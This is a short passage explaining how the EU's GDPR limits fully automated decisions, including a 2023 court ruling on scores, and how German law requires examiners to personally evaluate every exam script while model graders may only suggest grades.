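As Nagl explains, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. An employer or examiner who simply adopts a model's score may therefore break the rule even if a person signs the result.

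National law can go further. In Germany, an examiner must personally read and evaluate every exam script. A model grader may suggest a grade or point out a possible mistake, but it can't decide which scripts the examiner reads.
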